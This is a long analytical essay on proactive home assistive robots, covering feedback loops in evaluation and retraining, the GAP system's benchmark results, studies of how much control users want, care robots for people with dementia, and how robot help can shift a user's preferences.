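Offline evaluation selects the policy that does best against the recorded goals, which we can call p₀. The best policy overall is the one that does best against the goals it gives rise to. The theorem is

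max over p of V(p, H(p)) ≥ V(p₀, H(p₀))

So a policy p₀ fitted to recorded goals does no better than the best policy that accounts for H. This is true almost by definition, because p₀ is one of the policies compared on the left-hand side. An invented example shows how the two policies can differ.

| What the robot does | Net value of the usual breakfast | Net value of an omelette |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9 |
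| Makes the toast | 12 | 14 |
| Chops the vegetables | 10 | 15 |

Without a robot, the user makes the usual breakfast, so the record contains only that. Judged against the record, making toast has a value of 12 and chopping vegetables has a value of 10, so the designer chooses toast. Once the robot makes toast, the user has time for an omelette, and the value rises to 14, but it would have been 15 if the robot had chopped the vegetables. Offline evaluation ranked chopping lower because nobody needed chopped vegetables in the record.

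Patel and Chernova add that the fitted policy is strictly worse whenever the user adopts new goals that it doesn't serve as well as possible. This holds only if the user always forms the goals that are best for them. If such a user makes an omelette with the fitted policy's help, and chopping would have helped more, then they would be better off with a robot that chops, because they would either still make the omelette or choose a goal that is at least as good for them.

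A corollary states that if people's goals don't adapt, so that H(p) = g₀ for every policy, the policy fitted to recorded goals is also the best one when the robot is in use. That follows, at least if misplaced objects cause no trouble of their own. But Patel and Chernova also state that there is a gap "precisely when the human adapts" to the fitted policy, which is too strong, because there can be a gap even when the human doesn't adapt to that policy. Suppose an omelette is worth only 11 when the robot makes the toast. The user then sticks to the usual breakfast, worth 12. Yet if the robot chopped vegetables instead, the user would still choose an omelette, worth 15. An engineer who watched this household would see no adaptation and might conclude that offline testing was good enough.

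The most important assumption is that newly formed goals are the user's own and better for them. In the model, users maximise their net value, the robot's costs are zero, and the same V measures value before and after the robot arrives, so a user who changes goals never ends up worse off. This fits the omelette case, but not the customer who takes the flavouring to avoid a fuss, or the tired user who eats at the table because the robot has laid it. For these people, V(p, H(p)) could be lower than V(p, g₀), and a test against recorded goals would overstate the value of the help. The theorem can't reveal this kind of harm because its assumptions rule it out. Whether robot-induced goals should count at all is a separate question.

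### When accepting looks like preferring

With the numbers in the table, a robot that keeps learning corrects itself. After a few weeks of omelettes, it learns that chopping is more useful than making toast. But if an omelette with toast is worth just 11, the robot sees only the usual breakfast and goes on making toast indefinitely.

Retraining can also give the robot a false picture of what the user likes. Suppose a user left alone picks breakfasts A and B equally often, and the robot starts setting out A every morning. When the user would have picked B, they accept A anyway 70% of the time, perhaps because it is already on the table. Over 100 mornings, the user eats A on the 50 when they wanted it and on 35 when they would have picked B, and insists on B on the other 15, so the record shows A on 85 mornings.

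A robot retrained on these mornings raises its estimate for A from 50% to 85%, although the user's tastes haven't changed. If it asks before acting only when it is unsure, it may now stop asking. If it had set out B instead, the record would show B on 85 mornings. A lead of one or two breakfasts in the original data could determine which option the robot sets out.

The robot's predictions would also look very good, since it predicts A with 85% confidence and the user eats A 85% of the time. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes this condition, performative stability, as one where predictions match the outcomes they induce rather than past data. The term comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020), which sets out a general theory of predictions that affect what they predict. A stable model needs no further retraining because new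 data match its predictions.

The 2020 theory's guarantee that retraining will settle at a stable point holds only under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model produces only a small change in people's behaviour. The breakfast robot violates this condition, because moving its estimate from 49% to 51% changes what it puts on the table every morning. It still settles, but on whichever breakfast it happened to favour.

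A stable model can still predict poorly. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) distinguishes it from the optimal model, which has the lowest error on the behaviour that the model itself causes and so is never worse than the stable one. According to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), the difference in error can be arbitrarily large. A review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), sorts training methods by whether they look for a stable model or the optimal one.

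For an assistive robot, however, looking for the optimum could make matters worse if "error" just means wrong predictions, because the best policy is then the one that makes the user most predictable. A robot that sets out nothing can predict this user's breakfast correctly only half the time. One that always sets out A is right 85% of the time, and would be right more often if it could wear down the user's remaining resistance.

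A more direct remedy would be for the robot to withhold help on randomly chosen mornings and see what the user picks. On those mornings, this user would choose A about half the time. But the user would go without help, and the robot would learn slowly, because ten such mornings could easily produce seven As or only three.

The robot could also record why each change happened. Wang and Srivastava (2026) found in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* that current software does this poorly. In their simulated households, a resident fell ill for ten days, and a drinking glass might move from the kitchen to the bedside table as a result. The robot had to find such objects without being told about the illness. A simple program that kept a list of every room where it had seen an object looked in the right room first 82.1% of the time. Two systems in which a language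 model kept only written summaries did so 77.0% and 76.0% of the time.

A week after the resident recovered, the systems that wrote summaries still had 426 notes placing an object in a room it had moved to during the illness, and none of the notes mentioned the illness. When the researchers gave one system the cause, it dropped that information in a later update in seven of eight runs. On the first day of a second illness, the systems that had kept the raw sightings lost about half as much accuracy as they had the first time, while those with only summaries did about as badly as before.

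The robots in that study only looked for objects, so they caused none of the changes. A robot that moves things can log its own actions, but the entry "robot set out A, user ate A" is the same for the 50 mornings when the user wanted A and the 35 when they wanted something else but accepted A.

### Testing with a user who reacts

Closed-loop evaluation lets the robot's actions take effect. In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) had already tested a helper whose partner could react to it, using VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. The helper had to work out what its partner was doing, such as setting the table or stocking the fridge, and join in. In most tests another program played the partner, but ten people also took part in 40 trials, some without a helper. The help worked about as well with people as with the program.

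In Puig and colleagues' mathematical model, a helper's action can change its partner's goal. In their experiments, however, the researchers assigned each goal, and a trial ended when the partner reached it. Patel and Chernova describe their closed-loop setup as the first, but that claim is fair only for the longer-term problem, in which a robot helps with a daily routine over several weeks and retrains on the results.

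They also used VirtualHome, with the same three households that Patel and colleagues used for SLaTe-PRO. Each simulated user follows a recorded schedule, skips any move the robot has already made, and fetches objects from wherever the robot has left them. The scripted version of the user does only this. In the other version, a language model (GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model) decides how the user responds when the robot does something that doesn't match the plan. The user can leave the object there, put it back or take it straight to where they will need it. Each robot retrained every five days on everything that had happened, including its own actions.

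Suppose a user would make 100 moves in a day without the robot. The robot saves 40 of them and makes another 10 harder by leaving objects in unexpected places. The user also makes 5 extra moves to undo its actions. Patel and Chernova would report net savings of 35% and a "perturbed" share of 10%. They also calculate an F1 score from these counts.

The GAP paper compared four systems: SLaTe-PRO, STREAK (a 2025 system designed to keep learning as a household changes), a language model that only predicted the user's next moves, and GAP itself. It also included an oracle that knows the user's future moves and acts one ten-minute step ahead, as an upper bound on performance.

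| System | F1 offline | F1, scripted user | F1, language-model user | Net moves saved, language-model user | Moves perturbed, language-model user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| Language model alone | not reported | 0.310 | 0.076 | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| GAP | not reported | 0.452 | 0.388 | 17.7% | 11.7% |
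| Oracle | not reported | 0.651 | 0.617 | 44.4% | 8.2% |

With the language-model user, SLaTe-PRO saved almost no moves. STREAK created so much extra work that a real user would presumably have switched it off. For every 100 moves in an ordinary day, its user had to make about 160 extra ones, even though the researchers had limited the robot to two actions per step.

The fall in F1 somewhat exaggerates the effect of closing the loop, because it comes partly from a harder test that counts moves differently. With the language-model user, even the oracle scores only 0.617, which is below what SLaTe-PRO and STREAK scored offline. The oracle knows the future, but it loses points because users often make several moves within the same ten minutes and it can't get ahead of all of them. The offline test has no such limit, and it scores overlapping half-hour windows, so the same move can count more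 than once. Even so, SLaTe-PRO reaches only about a third of the oracle's score.

Offline results can be misleading even when the user doesn't change their mind. Most of SLaTe-PRO's drop in F1 also appears with the scripted user, whose only reaction to the robot is to fetch what it has moved. F1 falls from 0.634 to 0.264 with this user, and to 0.216 with the language model.

Patel and Chernova also tried to isolate the effect of retraining. Again using the scripted user, they had the robots only watch until the last five days, so the training data contained none of the robots' own actions. SLaTe-PRO saved 24.2% of moves this way, compared with 16.6% when it had been acting and retraining all along. GAP saved 36.1%, compared with 30.8%. These differences are the closest the paper comes to measuring the feedback loop, though a robot that acts for only five days also has less time to put objects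 out of place. STREAK did much better when it had been acting all along, saving 20.3% instead of 0.4%, which Patel and Chernova attribute to its continual-learning design.

### How GAP works

GAP (grounding, anticipation and planning) differs from SLaTe-PRO and STREAK mainly by reasoning about goals as well as individual moves. Without being given a list of goals in advance, a language model divides each day's log of object movements into episodes with names such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast". It reuses old names where it can, and merges or renames them when they no longer fit.

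For each goal, GAP builds a graph of the user's usual steps, their order and their timing. During the day, it uses a particle filter like the one in Fu and colleagues' system to keep 1,000 guesses about which goals are under way. A separate neural network predicts which goal will come next and when it will start. The planner then lists possible moves and scores them by how likely they are, whether the user has completed the earlier steps, whether it is too soon, and how often the user has left the same placement unchanged. If the user undoes a placement, GAP becomes less likely to repeat it that day.

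GAP's graph helps when the robot does part of a task itself. If the robot has already put the bowl on the table, the goal is still breakfast, and the graph still shows milk as the next step. SLaTe-PRO, by contrast, predicts from the sequence of events, which now looks different from the sequences it learned from.

With the language-model user, GAP saved a net 17.7% of moves, about 40% of what the oracle saved. But it also perturbed 11.7% of moves, and Patel and Chernova don't combine the two figures because they don't know how much trouble a perturbed move causes. GAP is worth having if each perturbed move adds less effort than about 1.5 moves (17.7 ÷ 11.7). Picking up a bowl from the next counter adds less than that, but searching several cupboards for it could easily add more. About a quarter of GAP's actions prepared for goals the user had not yet started, and these were right less often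 than its help with current goals (53% compared with 62%).

GAP still treats acceptance as a sign that its help was useful. In the example of the two breakfasts, it would count all 85 mornings in favour of setting out A. It also adjusts how far ahead it may act. The limit for an action rises by 1.7 minutes each time the user lets a placement stand and falls by 3.3 minutes each time the user reverses or overrides one. If the user rejects fewer than one placement in three, the limit keeps rising, up to two hours. GAP therefore acts furthest ahead on its own plans with the users who resist least, much like the table-carrying robot that kept pushing until people refused.

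Patel and Chernova also tried to break the feedback loop by retraining only on the user's own actions and the robot actions that the user had accepted. This made things worse. With the scripted user, net savings fell by 14.3 percentage points and the share of perturbed moves rose by 19.1 points. Patel and Chernova suggest that a robot trained without its rejected actions is less prepared for the disorder that such actions cause. Filtering out rejected actions wouldn't have corrected the breakfast record either, because it keeps the 35 mornings on which the user went along with A.

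### What the simulated user could not do

None of these simulations tested whether help changes people's goals. Each time the language model responded to the robot, it received a list of the user's planned moves for the next two hours and was told to treat it as complete. It could only allow, undo or redirect what the robot had done, and could not tell the robot to stop. It might take a laptop to the desk earlier than planned, but finding the toast ready could not lead it to make an omelette.

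In the theorem's notation, H(p) stayed at g₀ apart from small changes in timing, so by Patel and Chernova's own corollary the gap due to new goals should be close to zero. The collapse of SLaTe-PRO and STREAK is therefore evidence about misplaced objects and retraining, and does not support the claim that robots need to anticipate new goals. Patel and Chernova acknowledge that their simulated users were not allowed to form new goals, and that understanding how people adapt their goals will require long-term real-world studies.

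The language model may also be a poor guide to how people react to a robot's mistakes. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people who played customers talking to a customer-service program. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 out of 100 for resemblance to human users, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The models tended to be too cooperative. When the program made a mistake, they quietly tried something else where people would have objected, which made the program look more successful than it was.

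*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested similar tasks and found that simulated users made programs look too good on moderately difficult ones and too bad on hard ones. Neither study involved robots or moved objects, so it is hard to say whether GAP's 17.7% is too high or too low.

Programmers could give the simulated user a longer list of goals, including making omelettes. They would then have to decide how often spare time leads to a new goal, and the simulation would reproduce that assumption, as it did with the simulated people in Tian and colleagues' tray example. A user who no longer has to make toast might cook something better or just leave for work ten minutes earlier. The HOMER+ data can't show how often either would happen, because they describe what people do without a robot.

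## How much control do users want, and who else sets the goal?

The simulated residents in those tests could not tell the robot to stop helping, as real people can. Researchers have asked people how much they want a robot to do without being asked. Their answers vary a good deal, partly because "control" can mean deciding when the robot acts, how its arm moves or what the work is for. Most of the experiments vary only when the robot acts or how it moves.

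### Who should make the first move?

Healthy people doing routine tasks seem fairly willing to let a robot take the lead. Gombolay and colleagues found that people would give a robot the authority to plan their team's work because it made the team more efficient, according to *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, 2016).

Baraglia and colleagues asked when a robot should step in during a task. Eighteen people each arranged objects on trays with a two-armed robot under three conditions. In one, the robot helped only when the participant said, "Robot, can you help me?" In another, which the researchers call reactive help, it waited until the participant seemed stuck or running late. In the third, proactive help, it did whatever it could without getting in the participant's way. The 2022 survey of assistive robotics uses "reactive"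 differently, for help that follows a command.

Thirteen of the 18 participants ranked proactive help first, four preferred to ask, and one preferred reactive help. Fourteen ranked reactive help last. In a separate question, 12 said they would rather let the robot take the initiative, and six wanted control over its actions. Both kinds of tray took significantly longer to finish when participants had to ask for help than when the robot was proactive.

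Participants rated the quality of the interaction about equally whether they asked for help or the robot offered it. The robot did about half the work in both conditions. With reactive help, by contrast, it moved only one or two objects per tray, and some participants called the robot "lazy". People may therefore have cared more about how much the robot did than about who initiated the help.

Baraglia and colleagues recommend that collaborative robots be proactive whenever possible. But their robot had little chance of misjudging the goal, because the researchers had programmed it with the same finished tray that was shown on each participant's sheet. Participants gave up control over timing, but they had no say in the goal in any condition. Someone who is happy for a robot to put a cup on the tray might still object if it decided they should have tea.

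People also hesitate to ask for help for reasons that have little to do with wanting control. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues, 2025), 20 people built a 32-piece puzzle beside a robot arm that fetched pieces on command. The researchers had hidden the 23rd piece in a cardboard box. Participants who got stuck could call a human assistant in another room, who couldn't see them. On average, they waited 2.1 minutes to call after realising they needed help, and two never called. In interviews afterwards, 13 said they were afraid of bothering the assistant, and seven of being judged.

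The interviews also covered who should initiate help. With a human helper, 14 of the 20 participants preferred to ask for help and six preferred to receive it without asking. With a robot helper, 11 liked the idea of asking and 11 liked the idea of unprompted help, so at least two liked both, and the figures don't show a preference for either. San Martin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that users prefer proactive robots. Their participants were also only imagining a robot helper, since the help they received came from a person.

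Seven participants wanted hints instead of complete help, and five of them wanted the robot to point to the missing piece and let them fetch it. With a hint like this, people don't have to ask for help and still make the next move themselves. The hint is fairly harmless in a puzzle, where only one piece is right. It may be less so when a robot points to one of three candies, because that choice has no right answer.

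### When the arm stands in for your own

The participants in both studies had full use of their arms. For somebody who can't lift a cup, a robot arm may be the only way to drink without another person's help. That person has more to gain from automation than a healthy volunteer, and more to lose if the arm overrides them.

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) describes two studies of assistive robots. In a 2020 study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, people with mobility impairments who ate with a robot's help tended to prefer the modes that took more effort but gave them more control. In an earlier study, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks, either manually or with full autonomy. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

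One expert user told Bhattacharjee and colleagues that picking up a piece of fruit with a robot arm and bringing it to their mouth could take up to 45 minutes. Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024) cite this example in *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* and report a similar preference for control in their own study.

They asked ten power wheelchair users, none of whom had used a robot arm before, to prepare popcorn with one by filling a cup with kernels, pouring them into a jug and putting on the lid. The first time, participants steered the arm close to a marker and tapped a circle on a touchscreen, and software carried out the next few steps. The second time, participants did everything with a joystick. It could control only a couple of the arm's movements at once, so they had to keep switching modes.

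The joystick version took 940 seconds on average, compared with 328 with the software. Participants switched modes about 165 times instead of 17, and only 30% got the lid on at the first attempt, compared with 90%. They also found the joystick significantly more mentally demanding.

In a third round, participants could steer the arm and ask for help whenever they liked, with an investigator playing the part of the software. When asked which of the three arrangements they preferred, seven participants chose the joystick, three chose steering with help on request, and none chose the version where the software mostly controlled the arm.

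Many of them said they wanted to feel that they had done the job themselves. One said it mattered that "my hand is on the joystick", even though the robot was holding the cup. Another, when told they could have the robot take over, replied "I'm not a coward". Styler and colleagues suggest that words such as "help" and "takeover" may put people off using the software.

But some people who preferred the joystick still asked for help. Seven of the ten participants asked for it in the third round, for example because they couldn't see past the arm or were getting tired. Only three people preferred the third round's arrangement, so at least four of those seven preferred the joystick. Several participants also liked the idea of having the software as a backup for bad days.

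The result may not apply to the people who need robot arms most. Styler and colleagues recruited their participants at the National Veterans Wheelchair Games, a sports event that they acknowledge attracts competitive people. The participants' median score on a scale of arm and hand function from 0 to 128 was 83, compared with 5 for people who already own such arms. All the participants also used the joystick second, after the software had shown them the task. Spending an extra ten minutes on popcorn once is also very different from spending an extra ten minutes on every meal.

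Thirty healthy adults gave nearly the opposite answer in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026). They worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, each controlling a robot with an eye tracker and a cap that recorded brain signals while they imagined a movement. With the least automation, they steered the robot by looking at parts of the screen and chose each object and action. With partial automation, they still chose objects and actions, but the robot drove itself to the places they selected. With full automation, they chose only a food and a drink.

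| | Least automation | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials, out of 15 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Trials that ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Average time to complete the task | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

Participants generally preferred full automation, which also took the least work. However, five fully automated trials failed, and in each the robot must have brought the wrong item. The only other way to fail was to run past ten minutes, and no fully automated trial did. These errors are not very surprising, because the software that interpreted the brain signals had to distinguish between two options and got only 59% right in tests.

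With full automation, people kept control of the goal in principle, but the robot often misread it. The mistakes mattered little to them, because the researchers had told them what to order and the pasta was simulated. Someone who depended on the robot for dinner might well choose the slower arrangement that delivers the right meal more often.

### What does a sense of agency measure?

Douglas and colleagues argue that partial automation also has the advantage of preserving the user's sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an action and its effects. Their evidence for this is weak. Scores for positive agency differed across the three levels overall (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly.

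Researchers can measure the sense of agency in two main ways. The more direct one is a questionnaire, which records a considered judgement. Collier and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with four statements, including "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." The other method is meant to detect a feeling that people may not put into words. Participants do something, such as pressing a button, and then estimate how long the result took to appear. People tend to underestimate this delay when they caused the result themselves, an effect called intentional binding.

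According to one theory, the comparator model, people compare what they expected their action to do with what happened, and their sense of agency drops if they notice a mismatch. A robot that changes users' commands should therefore reduce their sense of agency, and Collier and colleagues found that it did.

In their experiment, 24 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can. The system combined their commands with the robot's, as in the blending formula described earlier, but with the robot's weight, a, fixed in advance at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. As the weight rose, participants felt less in control, and the arm took a shorter path to the can. The correlation between agency scores and path length was 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer path.

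This trade-off is only a tendency. In some trials, participants rated their agency above neutral even though the arm took close to the shortest path. The correlation also treats the 120 trials as independent, although each person contributed five. Collier and colleagues cite other research in which more automation increased people's sense of agency.

They also propose that a robot monitor the user's sense of agency as it works by measuring the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the arm takes. If the user pushes forward and the robot's own command is to go right at the same speed, the angle is about 18° when a is 0.25, 45° when a is 0.5 and 90° when a is 1. A designer could limit a to keep the angle small. But like the disagreement score in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the angle drops to zero if the user gives in and pushes right.

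Even a perfect measure of agency would not show who set the goal. In Collier and colleagues' experiment, the researchers chose the can that everyone had to reach for. Agency scores varied with who steered the arm. When a was 0, participants controlled the arm's direction completely and felt that they did, but they had no more say over the goal than when a was 1.

People can also credit themselves with things the robot did. Collier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took credit for improvements in their performance even though they knew they had received help. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, some of the students didn't notice that the robot arm had taken over. A user could therefore feel fully in control while the arm reached for a cup the robot had chosen.

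In the second part of the study, Collier and colleagues let participants choose the amount of help with a dial, which they could turn at any time. The dial started at 0.5. In about 54% of 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5. It was near 1 in about 20% and at 0 in about 5%. In two thirds of the trials, participants never changed the setting while working.

Participants could change how much the robot helped, but many left the dial at the equal split the designers had set. This might mean that most people like an equal split, but as Collier and colleagues acknowledge, the starting position may have biased them. Turning the dial while steering a robot arm also takes some effort.

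### Whose goals does the robot serve?

In most homes, schools and clinics, several people have an interest in what the robot does, so leaving the goal entirely to the user, as the 2022 survey does, is harder there than in a laboratory with one user. Newman and colleagues therefore distinguish between "targets of assistance", whose goals the robot serves, and "interactants", whom it must take into account without serving their goals.

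In one imagined case, a person with a spinal cord injury uses a robot arm to eat with friends at a restaurant. If the arm only has to avoid hitting the friends, they are interactants. If it also serves them food, they become targets, and the arm needs a way to decide whom to serve first. The designer has to choose which role the friends have, because eating together doesn't determine it.

What an assistive robot is for can depend on whom it serves. A tutoring robot that serves the teacher will try to get a child through the curriculum, while one that serves the child may follow the child's interests. In rehabilitation, a doctor may want the patient to finish tedious exercises that the patient would rather skip. A robot that makes the exercises more enjoyable may help both of them, but it does so by making the patient more willing to follow the doctor's plan.

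Newman and colleagues also discuss robots that collect information from people who have had strokes. A stroke can leave someone unable to give the usual social signals, which may unfairly lower a doctor's opinion of them, and a robot could avoid this bias. But Newman and colleagues point out that nobody asks these patients whether they would rather talk to the doctor anyway. Somebody else has decided that avoiding the bias matters more than the lost conversation.

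The survey offers no general technical solution. It advises designers to list everyone whose goals the robot should serve and to consider how those goals might conflict. This is sensible advice, but the survey's definition of assistance requires a single shared goal. If a teacher and a child want different things, no such goal exists until somebody decides between them. Manufacturers don't fit neatly into either category, because they are rarely present but decide what the robot can do and how it behaves by default.

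### A question that takes yes or no

ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a home where several people have a stake in one robot. Brian Marquis, 59, of New Hampshire, has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Several times a day, a wheeled robot that he and his wife call Robbie rolls into the living room, asks whether he wants to exercise, and tells him to answer yes or no. When he says yes, it shows him an exercise video. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water.

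Robbie follows a care protocol that hangs on the couple's wall, according to the Los Angeles Times version of the story, *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*. The protocol covers exercise, meals, medicine, washing and the evening routine, and whoever wrote it decided in advance what Brian should be doing. Strictly speaking, this kind of help is not anticipatory, because the robot acts on a plan and not on a prediction of Brian's goals.

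The story does not identify that person, but it explains how the robot got there. Brian's wife, Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, had struggled to find enough home care. She wrote to Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, to ask about robotic dogs. Begum's laboratory is piloting the robot with money from the National Institute on Aging. The robot is a Stretch 4, which Hello Robot sells for nearly $30,000.

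In the survey's terms, Brenda is as much a target of assistance as Brian. She says the robot has freed her from hours of work every day, and that she can now buy groceries or play mahjong while it looks after him. Begum says she aims to reduce the burden on caregivers. Both spouses benefit, but their interests are not identical. If Brian doesn't feel like lunch, skipping it may suit him but worry her.

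Brian's "yes" settles only whether he exercises now. The protocol already sets exercise as the goal, and his answer doesn't settle whether it should, how often the robot should bring it up, or whether he wants the robot at all. The question also gives him no way to suggest a walk instead.

How much that is worth depends on what happens when he says no, which the story does not report. He has a real veto if the robot accepts his answer, but if it asks again every ten minutes, he may eventually say yes just to be left alone. He may also not remember that he already refused. How the robot should respond probably depends on the prompt, since skipping a workout matters less than skipping medicine. If he refuses medicine, the robot might have to tell his wife, Brenda. That could keep him safe, but he should know in advance that the robot may report on him to her.

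Brian's comments on the arrangement as a whole are better evidence of his goals than any single yes. He told the reporter that he can't remember to wash his face and armpits, and that the robot had "set me free almost". This suggests he already wanted to wash but couldn't remember to. The washing prompts also start only after he has gone into the bathroom, so they build on something he has chosen to do. But the exercise prompt interrupts whatever he is doing, and his comments don't show that he would have chosen to exercise every day.

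One way to find out would be to go through the protocol with him on a good day, let him cross things out, and repeat this every few months. He would then have a say in the list as well as in each prompt. This would not fully solve the problem, because his wishes may differ between good days and bad ones, and somebody has to decide which to follow.

People with dementia sometimes turn down help from robots, or at least don't use it. In *Co-STAR* (2026), researchers placed a robot in the homes of nine people with dementia for a week. It offered cognitive stimulation therapy, which aims to improve thinking and quality of life without drugs. All nine could give informed consent, and their partners also consented where applicable. The researchers asked them to use the robot every day, for a total of 63 sessions, but they completed only 31. One person completed eight, and a 98-year-old man completed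 none.

Forgetfulness or technical trouble may explain some of the missing sessions, so they can't all count as refusals. But a person can quietly decline therapy by not using the robot, which is harder to do when the robot comes into the living room and waits for an answer.

Caregivers can also shape the goal before a robot reaches anyone's home. In *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025) designed a robot to deliver the therapy because family members often don't keep it up. They drew their design guidelines from 16 caregivers and professionals, then tested a prototype with three professionals and five people with dementia. The people with dementia enjoyed it and said they would use it over the long term, but they tried it only after others had decided its purpose.

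The prototype's speech recognition also frequently failed to understand them. Such failures are a nuisance in conversation, but they could be more serious in a robot that relies on spoken answers to detect objections, because its user couldn't reliably refuse.

### Robots that encourage good habits

At least one company wants to bring this kind of prompting to people who aren't ill. Familiar Machines & Magic, whose founder Colin Angle cofounded the company behind the Roomba vacuum, has unveiled a furry four-legged robot called the Familiar. According to a June 2026 Fox News report, the company says the robot can learn its owner's routines, read facial expressions and encourage better habits. For example, it might nudge someone who has spent too long scrolling through bad news. It doesn't talk, but it could tap its owner with a paw as a reminder to move.

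Angle says the next era of robotics is about "machines that can build and sustain human connection". The company says it has not launched a commercial product, and it has announced no price or release date. So there is no evidence yet that the Familiar changes anyone's habits.

If somebody buys a Familiar to spend less time on their phone, they have chosen the goal and the paw tap serves it. It is less clear who chose the goal if the company decides which habits count as bad, or if the robot nudges a teenager whose parents bought it. The company may also have its own interest. It says the robot has to build a long-term connection with its owner, but an owner who wanted less screen time may not want to spend the time they save with a robot.

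The European Union's ban on manipulative AI probably doesn't cover ordinary prompting of this kind. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions. It separately prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability, which is more relevant to robots that work with people who have dementia. Both prohibitions apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A robot that openly asks a man whether he would like to exercise is unlikely to meet either condition. According to the Act's preamble, the bans also should not affect lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation. They could, however, apply to a robot that took advantage of its owner's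 memory loss to sell them the same subscription every month, or that kept pressing someone with a heart condition to exercise until they gave in.

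## Which preferences should a robot serve if its help can change them?

The EU's ban on manipulative AI probably wouldn't stop a robot from gradually shifting a user's preference from porridge to eggs, since this does no significant harm. The robot's designer still has to decide whether it should. A common answer in AI research is that a robot should pursue what its user wants and learn what that is over time.

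Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this answer into a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both are scored by the same reward function, a mathematical statement of how good each outcome is for the human. Only the human knows this function, so the robot estimates it from what the human does, much as a robot arm infers which cup its user wants. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own, so one that sees its user make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for the user, not to want a cup itself.

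### Why uncertainty makes a robot defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game gives the robot a reason to accept correction, though they don't discuss whether it would. Suppose a robot can cook porridge or eggs and assigns equal probability to two kinds of user.

| | Value of porridge | Value of eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Porridge lover | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Egg lover | 0.6 | 1.2 |

If the robot cooks without asking, breakfast is worth 1.0 on average with eggs and 0.8 with porridge. If it waits until the user says what they want, each kind of user gets their favourite, and the average rises to 1.1. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay lowers that value by less than 0.1. Objections also help the robot learn what the user wants. If the user protests when the eggs come out of the fridge, they probably prefer porridge, and the robot does better on average by putting the eggs back.

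The robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. When it is 90% sure that its user is an egg lover, waiting is worth only 0.02 more than cooking eggs at once, and a slight delay could cancel that gain. A robot that is certain has no reason to wait, even if it is wrong.

The game also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, the human makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If they considered only their own turn, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then infer a strong liking for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 on their own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

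The office worker acts differently because of the robot, but what they want, modelled as a reward function, never changes. Patel and Chernova compare the result with their own proof that a robot fitted to recorded goals can fall short once people respond to it. The comparison is imperfect because the users in their proof form new goals in response to the robot.

### One user, two reward functions

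The game is defined so that the reward function can't change. It is chosen at random before the first move, and neither player can alter it afterwards. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), which uses the same game, describes the human as determining the objective.

Now suppose the porridge lover and the egg lover are the same person, before and after several weeks of robot-made eggs. In the original game, the robot could find out which of two people it was serving by watching and asking. Here each description is true at a different time, and the robot's cooking determines which will be true next month. Telling the robot to maximise the user's reward doesn't specify which reward function to use, and better learning wouldn't settle that. A robot that assumed a fixed reward function would also keep counting old evidence, as in the two-cup calculation, and might conclude that the user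 had always been fairly indifferent.

A robot that waits for commands avoids part of this problem, because the user tells it what they want at the time. Patel and Chernova argue that unprompted help is fundamentally a problem of value alignment, which means getting a machine to act according to a person's values. When the robot has no assigned task, designers can judge it only by the user's values.

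Patel and Chernova also see an advantage for home robots over general-purpose chatbots. A robot in one home works in a narrow setting and can learn that household's values in detail, including whether people take off their shoes indoors. That seems right, but working so closely with one household also gives the robot more opportunities to change the values it is learning.

They treat a single user's values as the ground truth. The robot may still disagree with the user about facts. If someone is about to step in front of a car they haven't seen, the robot shouldn't help them cross, because they wrongly believe the road is clear and presumably don't want to be hit. A new taste for eggs isn't a factual mistake.

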